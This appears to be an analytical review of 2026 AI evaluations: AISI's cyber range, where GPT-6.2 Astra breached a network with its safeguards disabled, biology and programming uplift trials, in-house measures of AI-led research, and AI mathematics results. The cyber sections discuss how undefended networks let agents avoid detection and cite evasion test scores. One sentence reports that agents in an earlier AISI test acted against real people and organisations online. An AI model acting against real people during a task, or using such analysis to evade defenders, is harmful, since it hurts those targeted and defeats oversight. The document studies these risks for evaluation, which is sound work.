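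GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some headlines reported this time as about five hours, but the typical run took nearly three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects a popular comparison between the model's five hours and five months of human work. AISI took five months to build the range, which does not show how long human attackers would need to break into it.

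Even with twelve successes in twelve attempts, the model's true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. The results also cannot show which Astra model is more likely to succeed, although GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper. These two models saturated Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer.

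*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. That is 29 times the cap AISI sets for the self-contained tasks in its time-horizon tests. At the same price per token, reaching the cap would cost less than $6.

AISI was particularly struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The change of test may explain some of this, since a model that can follow a planted route has less need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the new models' abilities must account for much of the difference. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

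### What made the test easier, and what made it harder

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which RAND had left on in its trial. The Zero Energy results therefore apply to people who have official access to a less restricted version, steal a model, or get around its safeguards. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

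A configuration error also gave the models a head start by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the beginning. They still had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The results therefore don't show how often the models would have broken in from outside. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range. Real networks also contain mistakes, and experts who reviewed the range's design missed this one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

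Zorz lists other ways the range was easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work properly inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The models had a narrow objective and did not have to steal research, do damage or keep their access for weeks.

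The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which AISI points out is unusual for a modern organisation. A large company offers an attacker more ways in, including employees to deceive and forgotten old machines, but it also has more to search. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

The absence of defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. A model could therefore work for 42 hours with no risk that somebody would notice and shut it out. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of catching the attacker and ending the attack, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would go undetected about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20%, and one lasting 5.3 hours about 57%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed could also make it more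 likely to succeed on a defended network.

A separate evaluation suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on single tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risks to real systems, but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

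AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so the two findings seem to conflict. But "hardened" has no standard meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been tougher. The head start and missing updates on Zero Energy could also explain part of the difference. Together, the two evaluations suggest that GPT-6 Astra could break into a carefully designed network that nobody was watching, and that a stronger defence could still stop it.

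Some conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, which AISI has restricted since its *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that agents in an earlier test had acted against real people and organisations online. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI used to allow access because real attackers have it. Without it, a model cannot look up documentation or download ready-made tools, so a test may understate what it could do in practice. The change also makes Zero Energy less comparable with earlier tests, in which access was standard. It may also explain some of the toolmaking that impressed AISI, because the models had to build tools they might otherwise have downloaded.

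AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this network, where better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the models' performance. The results are not a floor for attacks on real companies, though, because adding defenders and removing the head start could lower the success rate.

### The missing human comparison

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models needed only an objective, so almost anyone with the same unrestricted access could probably have got the same result.

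However, the test has no baseline. To measure how much the models would add to what people can already do, AISI would have to test human attackers on the range without AI.

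## Two randomised trials of AI help in research

Zero Energy had no human baseline, but randomised trials in laboratory biology and software development have included one. In both trials, AI helped less than experts had predicted.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of objectives, but no instructions or teacher.

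The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The control group's laptops blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Four members of the control group later said they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to about 17%.

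The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Others made the same mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The specialists closest to the subject were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 8% and 16%. Experts had long disagreed about how much novices could do without AI, so the control group's results were useful in themselves.

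Measures of partial progress favoured AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The results for steps within a task are linked, because people had to start the task to reach its later steps, so a gain on early steps carries through to later ones. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. RAND's trial had a similar result, with novices gaining most on the first questions.

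On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers tested several tasks, so one significant result could easily be luck.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They call this a modest benefit, which is the most likely reading, though the range includes no benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about whether a novice could complete a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and its contents and tested the tasks separately.

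### Better results on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain among 57 novices working on computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high.

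The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without scientific or technical backgrounds answered six of the eight sets of problems, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order. The researchers randomised access to AI only for the other 47 participants, who worked on longer technical problems. Alternating allows each person to be compared with themselves, but ten people are a small sample from which to generalise about novices. Some participants also had experience of testing AI models, so they may have used AI better than most beginners would.

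Still, the models available do not explain such a large difference, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

One reason is that a model can do nearly all the work of answering a written question. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, and on one set of problems they scored 49% while the novices with AI scored 25%. A novice could have gained a lot by copying the answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a manual skill more easily by watching it than by reading about it.

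Written tests also leave out some of the difficulty of laboratory work, because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical language. A novice in a laboratory must work out what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that AI users who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Such a mistake can waste days of work in a laboratory, rather than just losing a mark in a test.

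The studies also score success differently. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial's main outcome required success on three tasks. If AI helps with only two of them, the third can keep the overall success rate low.

On one of the eight problem sets, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, and the AI users did no better than the control group (53% compared with 58%). Much of the gain on the other sets may therefore have come from AI finding information. The evidence is only suggestive because this set had other faults, including a missing section in the participants' instructions.

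Frequent wrong advice from the models was also an obstacle in the laboratory, along with the novices' lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reported this in November 2026 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The finding fits an observation by Hong and colleagues that, on one task, AI users asked for supplies sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

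How much newer models would help novices depends on why the novices in the trial failed. A better chatbot might not help much if they lacked manual skill, but it could help considerably if they failed because of bad advice, and the transcript analysis found that 2026 models were more accurate. After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the transcript analysis came out, and the forecasts may prove too low.

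### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR ran its first trial of programmers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects (projects whose code anyone can read and reuse). The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

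Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a problem in earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts predicted larger cuts, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

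The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

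The slowdown is now of historical interest, because most participants used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and both models are long out of date. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising from experts working on large projects they knew very well, and thought that AI might speed up work on small or unfamiliar ones. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is more relevant today than the slowdown itself, because newer models do not make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without them.

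### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to give up AI.

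Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI.

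Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving across all ten tasks is 24%. If the developer holds back the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. The size of the error is uncertain because developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with, and such expectations were unreliable in the first trial. Time had also become harder to record, because some developers now left an AI agent working on one task while they did another, and it was unclear how many hours to count for each.

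METR is considering other designs, but they also have drawbacks. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but those tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.

### Self-reports and practice

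Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

People who use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped can work much faster without producing much more of value. A researcher might have AI build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project. Counting those days as time saved overstates how useful AI was.

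Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave figures of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could look at published work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The same doubts apply to AI companies' surveys of their own employees.

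The biology trial suggests that people don't always overestimate AI's help by a similar amount, so researchers can't apply one standard correction. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. How much people overestimate may depend on the feedback they get. It is easy to notice that an experiment has failed, but a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

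Neither trial gives clear evidence that people get better results as they use AI more. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task the researchers could check. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit from practice. The trials were also too short to show the effect of a year of regular use. In the hacking contest described earlier, experienced AI users succeeded far more often than beginners.

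### Trials that take longer than a model generation

The AI group in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This kept their tools up to date, but it means the result does not describe any one model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using one fixed model version throughout a trial. Researchers then know exactly what they tested, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the researchers publish.

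A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but adding another model to an existing trial would cost relatively little. The co-author thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The plan assumes that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger. Companies can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

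### Testing against a stated threshold

Even after a fast, well-run trial, a company still has to decide how large a gain should worry it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposes a rule for deciding this. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

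The paper compares its own study with ten earlier ones, but the results are hard to combine. Only three of the ten list more than 50 participants. Some studies measured the quality of written plans, while others measured the accuracy of answers or success in a laboratory. Trials from 2024 by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic found no statistically significant gain. A 2025 Anthropic trial reported that Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53, but it had only eight to ten people in each group. That figure is not comparable with the 4.16 from the computer-based study or the 1.4 from the laboratory study, because each measures something different.

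The three hands-on studies look less alarming than the written ones in this comparison, but only Active Site's had more than ten participants.

Under the proposed rule, AI provides "material uplift" if it raises experts' grades for a plan by an amount that is statistically significant, after correction for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale (10 points on a scale from 0 to 100). Both conditions must hold for people who use AI to write a plan from scratch and for people who use it to revise a plan they wrote without AI.

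Gupta and colleagues tried the rule on an unreleased model, with 527 non-expert participants and graders who did not know which plans had involved AI. The model met the test for material uplift in the radiological field but not in the other three. After the developers changed its training and filters, they retested it and it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Graders rated 19% to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on which of the four fields it covered. Good advice from the model was therefore not enough to produce a material gain for the people using it, much as in the laboratory trial.

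The rule prevents a tiny but statistically significant gain from counting as a serious one. However, the significance test compares the gain with zero, not with the 10% threshold. A measured gain of 12 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 22 would pass, even though the true gain might be well below 10. A model can also fail the test because the study was too small to detect a gain that matters. And nobody can carry out the plans to check whether a 10-point improvement in experts' grades would make a real attack more likely to succeed.

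*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a small pilot study, recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do instead of reducing uplift to a single yes-or-no test. A detailed description would be more informative about partial progress like that seen in Active Site's trial. But it would also leave a company free to decide after seeing the results whether they were serious enough to act on, which is harder to do when a threshold is set in advance.

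## How AI companies and scientists measure faster research

An AI company could measure how much AI speeds up its own research by taking AI away from a random half of its researchers. Some might refuse to work without it, as some developers did in METR's second trial. OpenAI and Anthropic instead study records of what their staff and models do each day. These records cover far more real work than any trial, but they have no control group, and the companies that publish them also sell the models.

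### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures, which OpenAI published in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

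*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI judged whether AI agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers chose to delegate to them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and had an AI agent classify the outcomes afterwards. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate substantially. Suppose that 40 of 100 sessions have no clear outcome and that agents succeed in 28 of the other 60. The reported success rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make OpenAI's figures too high, because agents can probably check and correct their work more easily on tasks with a clear outcome.

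The "jagged frontier" in the November report's title refers to agents' uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

With differences this large, the average success rate depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If monitoring made up 20% of the agents' tasks and inference code the other 80%, the average would be 36%. Changing the split to 40% and 60% would raise it to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise could be due to better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. The change in mix could also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents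 more may give them harder work.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. These figures measure how much the agents were used, so failed work counts the same as successful work.

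To estimate the value of agents, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best ones. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as valuable. The technical workers in METR's survey gave similar figures for the value of their work. But both surveys rely on self-reports, and the trade OpenAI asked about was hypothetical.

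In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI carries out. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated that the share of this work led by Claude had grown from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

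Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry behind the measure as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Claude can lead a task without making any such decision.

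The index weights tasks by human working time. If Claude led eight one-hour tasks and people led two tasks of 16 hours each, Claude would have led 80% of the tasks but 20% of the work. Without the weighting, a company could raise its figure by dividing small jobs into smaller ones.

Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index. If it consistently rated itself too highly, the figures for both months would be inflated, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in the model doing the rating could explain part of the rise. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor measures like this one.

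Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a success rate, so it would stay the same if researchers delegated half as much work. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and does not show how often Claude tried to lead a task and failed.

Neither figure measures speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took people no time, and AI didn't help with the rest, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising and correcting Claude.

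### Forty-five times as much code

Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code when the company published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites a securities filing. Anthropic also said in the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

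These two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code themselves as in 2024, which is implausible when engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Either Claude's share is much closer to 100%, or the two figures are based on different ways of counting code.

Anthropic does not treat code output as a measure of research. When it reported an eightfold rise in code output earlier in 2026, it said the figure almost certainly overstated the true gain. Tokenfeed reports that employees estimated a fourfold gain in a poll of 130 staff, and that Anthropic thought even this somewhat too high. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

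Besides making code longer, AI makes it easy enough to write that people use it for things that were not previously worth the trouble. A discussion on the forum LessWrong of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, includes an argument about this effect. Suppose that researchers spend half of their time coding and half on everything else, and that each finding needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, they could spend all of their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings, using twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code, let alone a 45-fold one, means that most of the extra code must be going into something else.

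Some of that code may still be useful. A good monitoring tool that nobody would have written by hand, for example, can save a training run. But that code is probably less valuable to research per line than the code people wrote by hand, because when each line took them time, they would have written the most valuable code first.

### How fast the models are improving

A better test of faster AI research is whether the models improve faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

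The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because earlier tests understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

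The acceleration of 1.9 compares the present with the past, and AI was not the only thing that changed, so the figure can't be read as AI's uplift. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI's uplift would be about 1.6. This rough calculation ignores any help AI already gave in the earlier period.

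In its own August risk report, Anthropic had concluded that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was less certain in the unpublished version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

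In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a measurement is this close to a threshold, the choice of wording can affect whether the public thinks it has been crossed.

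Outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's conclusion still carries more weight than Anthropic's word alone, because METR took no payment for the assessment and could disclose that redactions had happened.

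Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that used AI mainly to improve the second stage could therefore make much better models without changing its pretraining loss.

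### Why faster steps do not add up to equally fast research

If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI makes five weeks of that work ten times faster. That work now takes half a week and the rest still takes five weeks, so the project takes 5.5 weeks, which is about 1.8 times faster. The table gives the speedup for other cases.

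| Speed-up of the part AI helps with | AI helps with half of the project | AI helps with 90% of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 2.0 times | 10 times |

Making half of a project ten times faster saves no more time than making nine tenths of it twice as fast. Once AI has made one part very quick, speeding that part up further hardly matters, because the remaining slow part takes up most of the time. This is one way a company could produce 45 times as much code while its models improve only about twice as fast.

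OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Its September report found that high-level planning accounted for very little of agents' output. Agents had eased another bottleneck, the wait for technical help. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and one team ended its help sessions because attendance had fallen.

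Computing power is harder to replace. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents cannot account for the whole increase. In the same month, new security rules restricted work on the Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the fall. People had other work ready for the freed machines, which suggests that there were more worthwhile experiments than computers to run them on.

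The formula's assumption that the slow part stays slow may be too pessimistic. An AI that designs better experiments could reduce the number a team has to run, even if each takes as long as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### More ideas than scientists can test

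Scientists outside the AI companies report similar bottlenecks. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). Respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

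A hypothetical laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but lets the laboratory test only 12 a month, the backlog grows by eight every month. The laboratory's productivity would seem to have doubled if measured by the number of hypotheses, although it runs only 20% more tests. It may gain more than 20% if researchers can tell which 12 of the 20 hypotheses are best before testing them.

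The hours saved are the scientists' own guesses, like the gains in METR's survey. The answers about backlogs may be more reliable, because scientists can look at a list of untested ideas. But these answers do not show that AI caused the change, since a backlog would also grow if a laboratory lost a technician.

Whether time saved turns into discoveries also seems to depend on the field. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR study from August 2026, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, the search for more efficient ways to carry out a computation, in contrast to its findings on software vulnerabilities and mathematics. METR calls the result a puzzle, because in January another team had used a simple model and very little computing power to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it attempted. Part of the explanation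 may be that several AI companies have announced such improvements to their own systems, but AI companies keep the details private.

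## AI results in mathematics and cryptography in 2026

Progress in mathematics is easier to follow because mathematicians publish lists of unsolved problems, and anyone can count how many are solved each year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* calls this a crude metric. It is still better than counting papers, because AI makes it easy to write papers of little value, and the number of papers has doubled within a year in some areas of the main public archive. A count of solved problems is much harder to inflate when experts had tried and failed to solve them.

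### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is an average of less than one a year. At that pace, mathematicians would probably have solved at most one of the hundred in those six months, and at the pace of their best year they would have solved two. The choice of baseline could change the conclusion in the trials described earlier, but here the gap is so wide that AI made a very large difference by any reasonable baseline.

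djbinder found no support for the concern that AI's results might be mainly counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and a computer might find one by fast search, without any deep idea. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Ranking by mentions has the advantage of relying on what mathematicians wrote in their own papers rather than on a company's choice of problems. But it measures fame, which is only loosely related to importance. A question that matters to a whole field may have no agreed name, which makes it hard to count. A problem also has to stay open for a long time to collect many mentions. And each problem counts equally, so the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem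 in mathematics, adds no more to the total than the problem ranked hundredth.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs and judge which is more important. ProofAtlas describes the ranking as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. It lists 243 of the 500 problems as open but with special cases solved, so counting only solved problems misses a lot of partial progress.

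The date on which a problem is marked as solved can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On the site, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and somebody had only just noticed. This is less likely to affect djbinder's count, because a solution to one of the hundred most-discussed problems would seldom go unnoticed.

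### What two of the results proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

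On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under a smooth outside force, a fluid's speed can become infinite, which mathematicians call "blow-up". About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it.

The prize rules allow an outside force, but a fluid without one is the more natural case. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of blow-up for that case, produced with a lot of help from AI. Someone counting solved problems could record these two proofs as one success or two.

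In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, asking how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart if n points are placed on a flat surface. If the points form a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

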